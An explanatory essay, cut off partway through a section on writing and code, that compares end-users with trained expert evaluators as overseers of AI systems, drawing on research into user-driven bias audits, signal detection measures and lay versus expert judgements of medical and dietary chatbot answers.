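# Can end-users oversee AI systems as well as trained expert evaluators?

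## What does it mean for an end-user to oversee an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what it does and being able to detect problems and intervene. In high-risk settings such as medicine or hiring, appointed staff usually do this. End-users, people who use a system for their own purposes and have no professional training in evaluating it, now also do a lot of checking. They rate a chatbot's answers, report harms, join public tests and approve the work of AI agents. Whether they can do this as well as trained evaluators depends largely on the task and the resources they have.

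An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a code editor, so it can work for a while without its user and then report that it has finished. Someone who has asked a coding agent to build a small web application must then accept the work, send it back or look more closely. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about moments like this. One described checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Several did not realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, as when an AI cited an article that did not exist. The researchers had asked for examples of such lapses, so the interviews cannot show how common they are.

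On a strict definition, the person with YouTube open is not overseeing the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight never arises incidentally, and that an organisation has to give people the role, train them for it and fit them into its structures. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, likewise does not count patients who use a mental health chatbot as oversight personnel. EU law puts no duty of oversight on private users. Yet when *Keeping an Eye on AI* applies its own framework to automated insulin pumps, the main overseer from minute to minute is the patient. At the 2025 seminar, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University used the phrase "everyday oversight" for users who investigate and call out algorithmic failures. The disagreement is partly about words. Whether or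 not anyone has appointed them, people who can see what a system is doing and can stop it are often the last check on it.

### Three jobs

People searching for unknown problems have no set list of outputs to mark, and the fault may be of a kind that no one has thought of. Before release, professional testers search by red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to expose its failings. After release, users run into problems in everyday use, and some organise user audits, in which they search, alone or together, for harmful or biased behaviour. Nobody knows how many problems a system has in total, so a count of those found doesn't show what share was found.

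Judging a given output is a narrower task. A person looks at what the system produced, such as a diet plan, a diagnosis or a block of code, and decides whether it is good enough. Raters score outputs before release, users accept or reject them during use, and investigators review them after a harm occurs.

Users can stop a system only while it is in use, and they have limited time to do so. Judging an email correctly does little good once the agent has sent it. Stopping a system in time also seems to be a separate habit from checking each step. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users in the AI company Anthropic's usage data approve a coding agent's actions automatically more often, and also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual.

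With an insulin pump, different people can do these jobs. The system adjusts background insulin by itself and recommends doses at mealtimes. The patient judges each recommendation against what they have eaten, how much they have exercised and whether they feel shaky or sweaty, and can suspend the automation at any moment. Clinicians and engineers, who typically review pooled data every quarter, are mainly responsible for spotting glucose that runs too high after meals week after week. Gaube and colleagues call the patient's part real-time oversight and the clinicians' part systemic oversight, and add a compliance layer for people who enforce rules and contracts. Skill at one job is weak evidence of skill at another, so we shouldn't expect users to catch a wrong dose at night just because users have found harms that auditors missed.

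### Who does the checking

"Lay" means lacking expertise in the subject at hand, so a cardiologist is a lay user of a tax chatbot. Paid crowd workers, whom researchers and companies recruit through online platforms to rate or label outputs, are often lay people too, but unlike users, they have no purpose of their own for the output and are not affected by the result. An "expert" on such a platform may simply be a worker who passed a qualification test, as Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *SPHERE*, a template for documenting how researchers evaluate AI systems that people work with.

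A domain expert has training in the subject of the output, like a dietitian reading a meal plan, but may know little about AI. An AI specialist knows how models work and fail, but may not know whether the meal plan would hurt someone with kidney disease. A professional tester knows which cases to sample, how to score them, and what to record. An expert evaluator is anyone trained in one or more of these areas and appointed on that basis to test or judge AI systems.

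Who should judge an AI system depends on what the evaluation is meant to find out. Ma and colleagues note that domain experts can give more reliable judgements than non-experts, at greater cost, but that experts' perceptions may not match those of the people the system is for. In one study they cite, teachers evaluated a tutoring system meant for students. Some evaluations therefore collect both views. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot that the US standards institute NIST ran on seven applications from five organisations. The pilot combined model testing, red teaming, and field testing of people's regular interactions with the applications. The testers filled in questionnaires about their experience, and annotators marked up the dialogues.

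An "expert" may know the subject, the technology or the method of testing, and a person can easily have one kind of knowledge without the others. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises from their own fields, with 41 student answers each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or checking borderline grades, which requires some understanding of the technology and of sampling as well as the subject.

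End-users can lack a method for evaluating an AI system even when software is meant to supply one. *VERA* (2026) reports a trial of a dashboard for assessing language models against the EU's AI Act, in which only five of nine participants launched an evaluation at the first attempt. Two gave up within seconds, one ran out of time and one entered the address of the wrong page. Participants nonetheless rated the ease of launching a run without help at an average of 4.11 out of 5, though the sample was very small. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that even regulators, who have the authority to order an evaluation, rarely have the subject knowledge to design its criteria.

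Readers of an evaluation often cannot tell what kind of expert carried it out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models. Twelve gave some detail of the evaluators' expertise, and three described their background.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Knowledge is only part of what an overseer needs. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), considers oversight effective when human involvement has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

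- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks this, and so does someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default.
- Epistemic access, or knowledge of the situation: the person knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. The knowledge need not be perfect.
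- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and follow through. Supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles might be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, and the oversight would fail for that reason alone.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions software could meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

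The list rests on the argument that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it and they know of that action, can carry it out and want to. Sterz and colleagues equate moral responsibility with the combination of causal power, knowledge and self-control, so a user who could not have known that an output was faulty is not morally responsible for missing it, even if they approved it. The conditions come in degrees, and the words "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague because a factory robot and an admissions tool have different requirements. How much is enough in a given case remains an open question, so the list is more useful for identifying where oversight is weak than for deciding whether it is adequate.

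A typical user of the coding agent comes closest to meeting the condition of causal power, but that power is limited. They can refuse the output, close the program and often undo a change, but they cannot repair the model or withdraw it for everybody else. The agent may also have acted before they look.

Knowledge is the more serious gap. People often turn to an AI because they do not know the subject, and many also have a poor mental model of how the system works. Self-control is unreliable, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that when busy they might not even notice they had stopped thinking; another did notice and called it "a discipline problem". A run of good results weakens self-control further, because it is rational to stop watching a machine that is nearly always right. This feeds automation bias, the tendency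 to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking it.

Oversight also depends on the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues warn of a role conflict when the person who relies on a system's output must also oversee it. For example, a human resources manager may have to guard against unfairness while inviting only the candidates who look best. End-users are constantly in a similar position, because they want the application to run and have less reason to care about errors that would hurt a stranger than about errors that would hurt them.

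These limits vary from case to case. The insulin patient can suspend the pump, has bodily symptoms as a second source of evidence and has every reason to care, so oversight is more likely to fail because repeated alarms wear down the patient's attention. Experts don't automatically meet all four conditions either. An outside tester who knows everything about a model may still have no more than a pseudo-option if the developer is free to ignore the findings.

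### Measuring an overseer

Judging a given output is the easiest of the three jobs to score, because a researcher can plant errors and see who catches them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell faulty outputs from sound ones) from their response bias (how readily they report an error given the same evidence).

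Four measures are useful for judging how well someone oversees an AI system. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that they flag. Precision is the share of their flags that are right. Calibration is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. Some papers use these terms differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for instance, defines the hit rate as the probability of accepting correct advice, so someone who accepted everything would have a perfect hit rate.

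To illustrate how the measures fit together, suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are faulty. A user has a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10%, while an expert has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 4%. These numbers are invented.

| | User | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs caught (of 50) | 15 | 30 |
| Faulty outputs missed | 35 | 20 |
| Sound outputs wrongly flagged (of 950) | 95 | 38 |
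| All flags | 110 | 68 |
| Precision | about 14% | about 44% |

The expert is clearly better but still misses 20 faults. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output, so each miss that ends in acceptance is a case of it. More than half of the expert's flags are mistaken because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1.

Accuracy alone would not show any of this. The user classifies 870 of the 1,000 outputs correctly and the expert 942, but someone who accepted every output without looking would classify 950 correctly and catch none of the 50 faulty ones.

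A user could match the expert's hit rate by flagging outputs more readily. But under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, a user who caught 30 of the 50 faults this way, with no gain in sensitivity, would also wrongly flag about 290 sound outputs. A warning to "be careful" may shift response bias in this way without making the person better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

Precision depends as much on the system as on the person. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were faulty, the same user with the same rates would catch 60 and wrongly flag 80, for a precision of about 43%, almost the same as the expert's figure above. If only 10 were faulty, about 13% of the expert's flags would be right. A fair comparison of users with experts therefore has to give both groups the same outputs. As systems become more reliable, a larger share of any checker's flags will be false alarms unless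 their false alarm rate falls too.

Measuring calibration also requires the person's stated confidence. If the user in the example felt 90% sure of every flag, they would be badly overconfident, since only 14% of the flags are right. Overconfidence about the outputs people accept is more dangerous. In a second study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. A user who catches just as few faults but knows which cases they can't judge is much better off, because they can ask someone else before accepting the work.

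## What do ordinary users find that expert evaluators miss?

Users have an advantage in finding unknown problems because they run into harms that nobody thought to test for. A user notices an odd result, suspects a pattern, tries other inputs and compares notes with other people. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) traces the term for this, "everyday algorithm auditing", to case studies by Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos and others. Experts developed most of their audit methods to detect statistical disparities. These methods can show that a system misclassifies gender more often for darker-skinned women, but they can easily miss a demeaning picture.

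### Two audits that began with a complaint

In September 2020, Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter. The site automatically cropped pictures to a uniform size for previews, and the preview kept showing Madland's face even after he changed the order and orientation of the images.

Other users tested his suspicion. They put Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, in one picture, with enough blank space between them that the preview could show only one face. They made versions with each man at the top, and the preview seemed to favour McConnell either way. People also argued about the cause. One suggested that the algorithm preferred faces with higher contrast. Another wanted to darken McConnell's face and lighten Obama's, in case a smile or glasses, rather than skin colour, explained the result. Someone else wrote a program to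 post test images systematically.

Twitter apologised. On 1 October it explained that the algorithm picked out the part of an image most likely to draw people's eyes, described how it had tested the algorithm, and admitted shortcomings in the method. It removed automatic cropping in May 2021. Users had found the problem and designed a reasonable first test, and specialist researchers they inspired later measured how differently the algorithm treated racial and gender groups.

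The Apple Card case is less clear. In November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, wrote that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Company staff told him it was "just the algorithm". Other customers, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar experiences. Goldman Sachs, the issuing bank, replied that it did not consider gender or marital status. New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days. About a year and a half later it reported finding no illegal discrimination against women and blamed poor management of the card's release. The journalist Liz O'Sullivan objected that the regulator's audit fell far short of modern standards.

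So the users may have been wrong about the cause, or right about something that the regulator's method did not detect. They had little way to find out which. Anyone could repeat the cropping test with two photographs, but to repeat Hansson's comparison, a person had to be married and apply for a credit card, which can affect their credit rating. Users can audit a system much better when they can change one thing at a time and see the result.

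### Who does the work

Li and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets about these two cases and two others. One was ImageNet Roulette, an art project that showed people the often offensive labels an image classifier gave their photographs. The other was Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as old paintings and often made people of colour look white. They sorted 1,800 of the tweets by hand according to what each contributed, then trained a classifier to sort the rest.

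Few tweets contained anything an auditor would recognise as testing. In the cropping case, 69% were emotional reactions, about 10% offered evidence and about 6% proposed an explanation. More than 10,000 people took part, and about 94% of them tweeted once. Seven of the ten accounts that posted most about cropping showed a research or technical background, though only one of the top ten did for Portrait AI. Everyday auditing is therefore partly the work of users who are also experts, helped by a crowd of other users.

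The crowd's reactions still mattered because they drew attention. For Portrait AI, 72.5% of the tweets offered evidence, but no celebrity took up the cause and few newspapers covered it. The developer added an apology to the app's description but had not fixed the problem when the study ended. For Apple Card, fewer than 4% of the tweets offered evidence and 85% passed on news or other information, yet a regulator stepped in almost at once. In these two cases, the official response followed publicity more closely than evidence. But four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their figures do not identify causes.

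### How users search for harm

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people to look for harmful bias in Google Images while thinking aloud. Participants first ran searches where the researchers already expected bias, such as for pictures of a librarian, a thug or a wedding, and then chose their own. For the next 14 days, they kept a diary of possible harms they came across online. Some also met in workshops to examine one another's reports.

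Participants usually spotted the bias the researchers had in mind and often added others. The researchers had chosen weddings, for example, because the results showed mostly Western, Christian ceremonies. Some participants also pointed out that the pictures showed no disabled people. The diaries produced 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching.

Participants drew on their own lives to decide what to look for. One searched for "gamer" after conversations with a partner about how few women play video games. The same participant, who was plus-size, noticed that pictures of a "group of people" lacked different body sizes. A professional tester could have tried either search, but might not have thought of it.

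The same reliance on experience made the judgements uneven. One participant concluded that the results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. One thought it would be fair for a search for "professor" to show mostly white men if most professors were white men. Another saw many women in a set of results and inferred that the field must be mostly female, treating the output they were supposed to examine as evidence about the world.

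Of the 160 reports, 77 described a problem as both algorithmic and harmful. This count doesn't measure accuracy, because DeVos and colleagues had encouraged people to submit cases they were unsure about, and nobody established which reports were correct. Ten participants said they found it hard to know whether a bias was really there. In the workshops, people were good at listing what they would need to find out, such as whether the person reporting a YouTube recommendation had personalised advertising switched on. A user who suspects a problem and knows what evidence is missing gives an expert a useful place to start.

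The study had no experts doing the same searches. It also recruited people from marginalised groups first, so it shows what varied and motivated users can find when asked to look, which is more than most users do.

### Why users see things that experts do not

Images of disabled people offer the clearest evidence that lived experience helps. In *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024), 25 people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images in eight focus groups and found that the models repeatedly reduced each disability to a stock figure. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 stereotypes that these reviewers identified. The pictures showed unhappy people in wheelchairs, equipment that no one could use, and disabled people styled like characters from superhero or horror films.

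*Disability Representations* (2024) supports the complaint about wheelchairs. At least 98% of the images that two models produced for "a disabled man" or "a disabled woman" showed a wheelchair, nearly always a manual one. Wheelchairs are easy to count once someone has said they are a problem, but a count alone probably would not have revealed that a superhero costume can be insulting.

People seem to find more harms when they write their own prompts. The 21 people with disabilities or health conditions in *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility* (2025) chose their own topics and wording, and raised harms involving race and class that earlier research had not discussed. One of the study's findings, according to *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), was that the models showed people as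 white by default.

However, most users lack lived experience relevant to any given harm. Mack and colleagues asked 103 people, 35 of them disabled, to rate how well generated pictures represented the disabled person in them. Before receiving any guidance, participants rated pictures with stereotypes 3.86 out of 7 on average and pictures without them 4.62, a modest difference given how widely the ratings varied. Being disabled did not always help participants notice stereotypes. Two disabled participants said they would be very likely to use a picture of a blind person wearing a blindfold, a common stereotype, and gave it the lowest possible mark only after they recognised the problem.

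Users also encounter a system in circumstances that its testers did not foresee. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) argues that expert audits can cover only the hypotheses that experts think to test, while users "witness algorithmic impacts that auditors do not". Part of the reason is what experts choose to examine. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of audits that look beyond the model, cites a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Users always encounter the model inside an app, with their own settings and history, while doing something else.

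The number of testers matters most when few people can recognise a harm. If one user in a hundred would notice it, ten randomly chosen testers have about a 10% chance of including such a person, while 500 have a more than 99% chance. A company can get the same benefit more cheaply by recruiting someone who can recognise the harm, but only if it knows what kind of harm to expect.

### Inviting the public to test

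Some organisations have tried to get these benefits without waiting for a scandal. After the cropping affair, Twitter published its code and in 2021 ran what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty, a competition to identify further harms, at the hacker convention DEF CON. According to Li and colleagues, entrants found several problems besides the racial bias users had already reported, and Twitter's researchers acknowledged that a professional audit cannot foresee every issue. Entrants needed technical skill to work from the published code, so the competition is stronger evidence that opening a system to outsiders helps than that ordinary users can find such problems.

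Other schemes require less of people. Google's AI Test Kitchen invited the public to try its conversational agents and report problems, and Meta has used Dynabench, a platform where people write inputs to make a model fail. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that lay users who audited a content-moderation algorithm with a research tool called IndieLabel found both the problems experts already knew about and biases no one had flagged. In NIST's pilot, separate annotators marked up users' dialogues, which makes sense because the person who triggers a failure may not be the best judge of it.

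Members of the public can also help decide what a system ought to do. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people audit AI systems for public services, drawing on 13 scenarios such as allocating housing or detecting immigration fraud. After watching a short video on AI bias and seeing a worked example, each participant assessed up to three systems, describing what the model might overlook, how bad a mistake would be, which groups it could hurt and whose interests the designers should put first.

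The users detected bias moderately well. In 81.5% of responses, they named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, but on average they named only 51.6% of the groups on the researchers' list. They often recognised risks related to race and national origin, but more often missed risks to parents and to older and younger people. Their risk ratings rose only slightly with the researchers' severity ratings, by 0.14 of a point on the users' scale for each extra point on the researchers' five-point scale.

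Jackson and colleagues think the participants' more important contribution was their reasoning about what is acceptable. Nearly three-quarters of participants rejected the idea that AI should base decisions only on "objective data", and most wanted systems to take people's backgrounds into account. Technical expertise carries less authority on this question. A statistician can calculate how a housing algorithm treats two groups, but has no special right to decide whether need should count for more than time on the waiting list.

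While 90% of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, almost half also agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider needs or well-being. Jackson and colleagues suggest that "main goals" may have been unclear. The participants were also online workers reading descriptions of systems that might never affect them. People who depend on public housing might have identified at-risk groups missing from the researchers' list, but the scoring would have counted those answers as mistakes.

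### Ten users and one expert

The invented example from the previous section shows how far having many users can make up for each user's low hit rate. An AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty, and a user has a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Suppose ten such users check every output independently. Each misses a given fault with probability 0.7, so all ten miss it with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. The chance that at least one of them flags it is therefore about 97%.

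False alarms add up in the same way. The chance that none of the ten users flags a sound output is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so about 65% of sound outputs draw at least one flag. The group catches about 49 of the 50 faults but also flags 619 sound outputs.

An obvious remedy is to act only when several people flag the same output.

| Rule | Faults caught (of 50) | Sound outputs flagged (of 950) | Precision |
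|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten users flags it | 49 | 619 | about 7% |
| At least two flag it | 43 | 251 | about 15% |
| At least three flag it | 31 | 67 | about 32% |
| One expert flags it | 30 | 38 | about 44% |

When a fault counts only if at least three people flag it, ten weak checkers catch about as many faults as the expert in the example, but with more false alarms. This rule works badly for harms that few users can recognize. If only one of the ten users can see that a picture is insulting, the rule discards that user's report, even though such reports are the reason to ask users at all.

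The calculation also assumes that users make mistakes independently, and they often won't. Suppose half of the faults are invisible to all ten users, perhaps because none of them knows the subject, and each user catches 60% of the rest. Every user still has a hit rate of 30%, but the group can't catch more than 25 faults, however many similar people join it. Ten users with different backgrounds are more useful than ten similar ones. On social media, people also see one another's posts before checking for themselves, which makes their errors more similar.

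Someone then has to sort the reports. Suppose the expert from the example reviews everything that at least one user flagged, with the same hit rate of 60% and false alarm rate of 4%. That leaves about 29 faults and 25 false alarms. The expert would have caught 30 faults alone, so the users have reduced the false alarms but haven't increased the number of faults found. Users help find more faults only if their reports help the expert see ones the expert would otherwise have missed. A flag alone is unlikely to do that, but an explanation of why the picture is insulting, or a pair of images that anyone can test, may well.

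Public platforms make the sorting harder because they split discussion across many conversations. Li and colleagues counted 883 conversations about Twitter's image cropping and more than 2,000 about Apple Card. Someone could post evidence without learning that another person had already found the same thing.

### The cases nobody hears about

The famous cases are selected successes. Li and colleagues picked theirs partly because they were highly visible, and at least three of the four led to some change. No one has a list of the audits that drew no attention, or of the harms that users never noticed. Portrait AI gives some idea of how many harms users might miss. People had installed its Android app more than a million times, but the researchers found only 1,226 people tweeting about its bias over 20 months. Most users kept posting their portraits with little comment on it.

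Some harms are also hard for any user to discover. A person rejected for housing by an algorithm may not know that an algorithm was involved, and cannot resubmit the application with one detail changed. Each user also sees only their own result. Users are therefore likely to find more of the harms visible on a screen and fewer of those that appear only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Counting only successful user audits will overstate how well users do overall.

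Defenders of user audits can reply that nobody knows what share of a system's faults expert audits find, either. Twitter had tested its cropping algorithm, but it took a PhD student's post to expose the problem. There may also be fewer thorough professional audits than the size of the field suggests. Of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 65.5% proposed an audit approach rather than applying an existing one.

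A few famous cases don't prove that experts are poor at finding problems or that users are good at it. But professional auditors can record which tests they ran, including those that found nothing, so readers can see what they left out. Users rarely keep such a record, so when a million people use an app and few complain, there is no way to tell how many of them looked for problems.

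## How do users and experts judge the same AI output?

When people judge a given output instead of searching for unknown problems, their verdict depends on what they think a good answer should contain. Users and experts differ on that before they read any output.

### What each group looks for

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked ten experts and ten lay users to write criteria for judging answers from large language models (LLMs). The experts were five registered dietitians and five mathematics teachers. The lay users had previously gone to a nutrition professional, a tutor or a teaching assistant for help. Each participant worked through three requests in one of the two subjects, such as advice on a breakfast cereal or a hint for an algebra problem. They first saw only the request and wrote what they would expect of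 an answer. Then they read three AI answers and revised their criteria or added new ones. Five language models did the same exercise.

| Request | What one expert wanted | What one lay user wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal | Cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for both fibre and protein | Every ingredient and all the nutrition facts |
| Diet for Crohn's disease | A daily fluid target worked out from body weight | A basic explanation of the disease and its effects |
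| Weight loss | No ketogenic diet or intermittent fasting | Examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods |
| Feedback on an algebra error | A statement that the student divided instead of subtracting | A warning if anything is wrong, with questions to re-teach the material |

An answer that recommended a very sugary cereal and listed its sugar correctly would satisfy the lay user and fail the dietitian. Dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about diet safety before reading any answers and 2.0 afterwards, while lay users wrote none at either stage. Dietitians also wanted the AI to ask follow-up questions, for instance about a person's dietary history. They wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about this before reading any answers, and lay users wrote none at that stage. Someone without a dietitian's training may not realise that good advice depends on a fact the AI never asked for.

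Lay users thought more than experts about whether they could use the answer. They wanted food within their budget, plain language, clear headings and bullet points. The experts wrote no criteria about formatting until they had read some answers. Dietitians evidently cared about clarity, but only thought of it after seeing real answers. Their average number of criteria about whether the output was understandable rose from zero to 4.2, well above the lay users' 1.8.

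Researchers call this change in people's standards as they read outputs "criteria drift". Sometimes it corrects an oversight, as when one dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. At other times people seemed to copy what they saw. After one answer opened by calling the product a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should say so right away. The criteria of all three groups became more alike because everyone was reacting to the same visible features.

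Agreement among people who have already read the output is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can all approve of the bullet points and all overlook what the answers left out. The language models were the extreme case, since their new criteria described what was already in the output and did not address errors or gaps. Szymanski and colleagues therefore want experts to set their criteria before seeing any output, as part of a staged workflow.

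Each group had five people per subject, so the averages are rough. The study also compares only the criteria people wrote. Nobody used those criteria to mark answers, so the results cannot show that experts catch more errors. A lay user who never thought to write "the diet must be safe" might still object to a dangerous diet.

### Medical advice

Medicine allows a more direct test, because physicians can identify wrong answers and researchers can then see whether other people notice them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3, an early language model, to answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, an online health service where doctors reply. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

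In the main experiment, 96 lay people each read ten questions, each with one answer, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written it. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers to be valid. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI advice as the doctors' advice.

These readers rarely objected to the AI answers, flagging 13% of the low-accuracy ones and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. This may be partly because the AI wrote more clearly than the doctors. Readers rated their understanding of the AI answers at about 4.5 out of 5, regardless of accuracy, and of the doctors' answers at 3.97. One doctor's reply, about taping fingers for American football, was hurried and full of typing errors.

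On a related task, another 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, as expected by chance, and felt about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

A bias against AI may have lowered the physicians' accuracy ratings, which the study used as the standard for judging the lay readers. Three of the four physicians later rated the doctors' answers as well, knowing which answers came from an AI, and marked the AI's answers lower on accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. An answer could also fall into the low-accuracy group because most of the physicians had marked it "maybe". For both reasons, lay readers may have been right to accept some of the answers in that group.

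Even so, other patients have been just as trusting. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening* (2025), ten Italian patients found ChatGPT's answers trustworthy in every case, while experts' average accuracy scores ranged from 3.7 to 4.3 depending on the scenario. The sample is tiny, but because the patients' ratings never varied, they could not be used to identify the weaker answers.

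People did much better in *But it sounded confident*, a survey by Denecke and Gabarron (2026). The 115 participants read 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Each complaint had two accurate answers and one inaccurate one. Depending on the complaint, 41.7% to 76.5% of participants rejected the inaccurate answer. 3.5% to 29.6% rejected an accurate answer.

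Across all the scenarios, Denecke and Gabarron's participants rejected 58% of the inaccurate answers, accepted 23% and were neutral about the rest. They also rejected 14% of the accurate answers. They were better than Shekar's readers at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, not just readier to object. A standard index of sensitivity, d′, is zero for someone who is guessing. Treating each group as a single judge, it is about 0.5 for Shekar's readers and 1.3 for Denecke and Gabarron's participants.

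Several features of the survey probably made errors easier to spot. The researchers had asked an AI tool to write inaccurate answers, and a deliberate error may be more obvious than one a chatbot makes while trying to be right. Participants also saw three answers to the same complaint, so a bad one could stand out. And Denecke and Gabarron decided which answers were accurate themselves, without having a clinician check.

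Participants did best on heartburn, which many people know from experience. They did worst on chest pain and on headache with disturbed vision, where only 41.7% rejected the bad advice. More than a third accepted the inaccurate headache advice. An average across topics can therefore make users look safer than they are, if they recognise errors about familiar complaints but miss errors that could be serious.

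### When patients are harsher than doctors

Users sometimes trust AI no more than experts do. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, collected 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China, then had GPT-4 answer the same patients' messages. Three oncologists and 20 cancer patients judged both sets of answers without being told which came from GPT-4. The researchers had removed GPT-4's disclaimers and its advice to see a professional, but left the rest of its wording unchanged.

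The patient and physician panels trusted the chatbot about equally when patients had asked only for an explanation of symptoms or test results, but they differed sharply on the 1,893 consultations about treatment decisions.

| Judgement of answers about treatment | Physicians' answers | Chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists: fully accurate | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Oncologists: fully complete | 96.9% | 97.6% |
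| Patients: at least moderately complete | 88.1% | 64.7% |
| Patients: at least moderately trustworthy | 93.3% | 50.7% |
| Oncologists: "great" or "excellent" empathy | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Patients: "great" or "excellent" empathy | 70.3% | 16.9% |

The patients did not even moderately trust about half of the chatbot's answers, while the oncologists found medical errors in about 3%. If the oncologists were right about accuracy, the patients' distrust was a poor guide to error, and a patient who ignored every answer they distrusted would have missed a lot of sound advice.

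On completeness, though, the panels were answering different questions. The oncologists judged whether an answer had left out anything clinically significant, while the patients judged whether it had fully addressed what the person wanted to know. An answer can easily pass one test and fail the other, so there is no reason to think the patients were mistaken.

The disagreement about empathy is harder to explain, and it runs against most earlier findings. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies, six of which directly compared answers from AI and physicians. In five of those six, raters found the AI more empathetic. But the raters across the ten studies ranged from patients to healthcare professionals, so a pooled result may hide a difference between them. Bai's patients were all undergoing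 cancer treatment and had exchanged messages with oncologists before, so they may have wanted something from a conversation about treatment that a healthy volunteer or an oncologist would not look for. But they were 20 volunteers out of 76 people invited, and only two of them read each consultation.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from what people believe about the source. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,280 people saw the same medical advice with different stated authors. People who thought an AI had written it, alone or with a physician, rated it as less reliable and less empathetic than people who thought a physician alone had written it. They were also less willing to follow it. The effects were small, and the label did not affect how easy people found the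 advice to understand. Shekar's physicians also seem to have reacted to the source, so a comparison is only fair if neither group knows who wrote the answer.

### Writing and code

Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no correct answer to check against, so researchers usually show people two outputs and ask which is better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) used this method with 516 college-educated general readers and 28 readers trained in creative writing on master of fine arts programmes. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers preferred human prose by about eight to one for writing quality, while the general readers favoured the AI's writing.

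*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar split when the AI was only prompted. Experts preferred the human text 82.7% of the time, compared with 44.0% for lay judges. After the AI was fine-tuned (trained further) on high-quality books, both groups preferred its text, experts 62.2% of the time and lay judges 68.9%.

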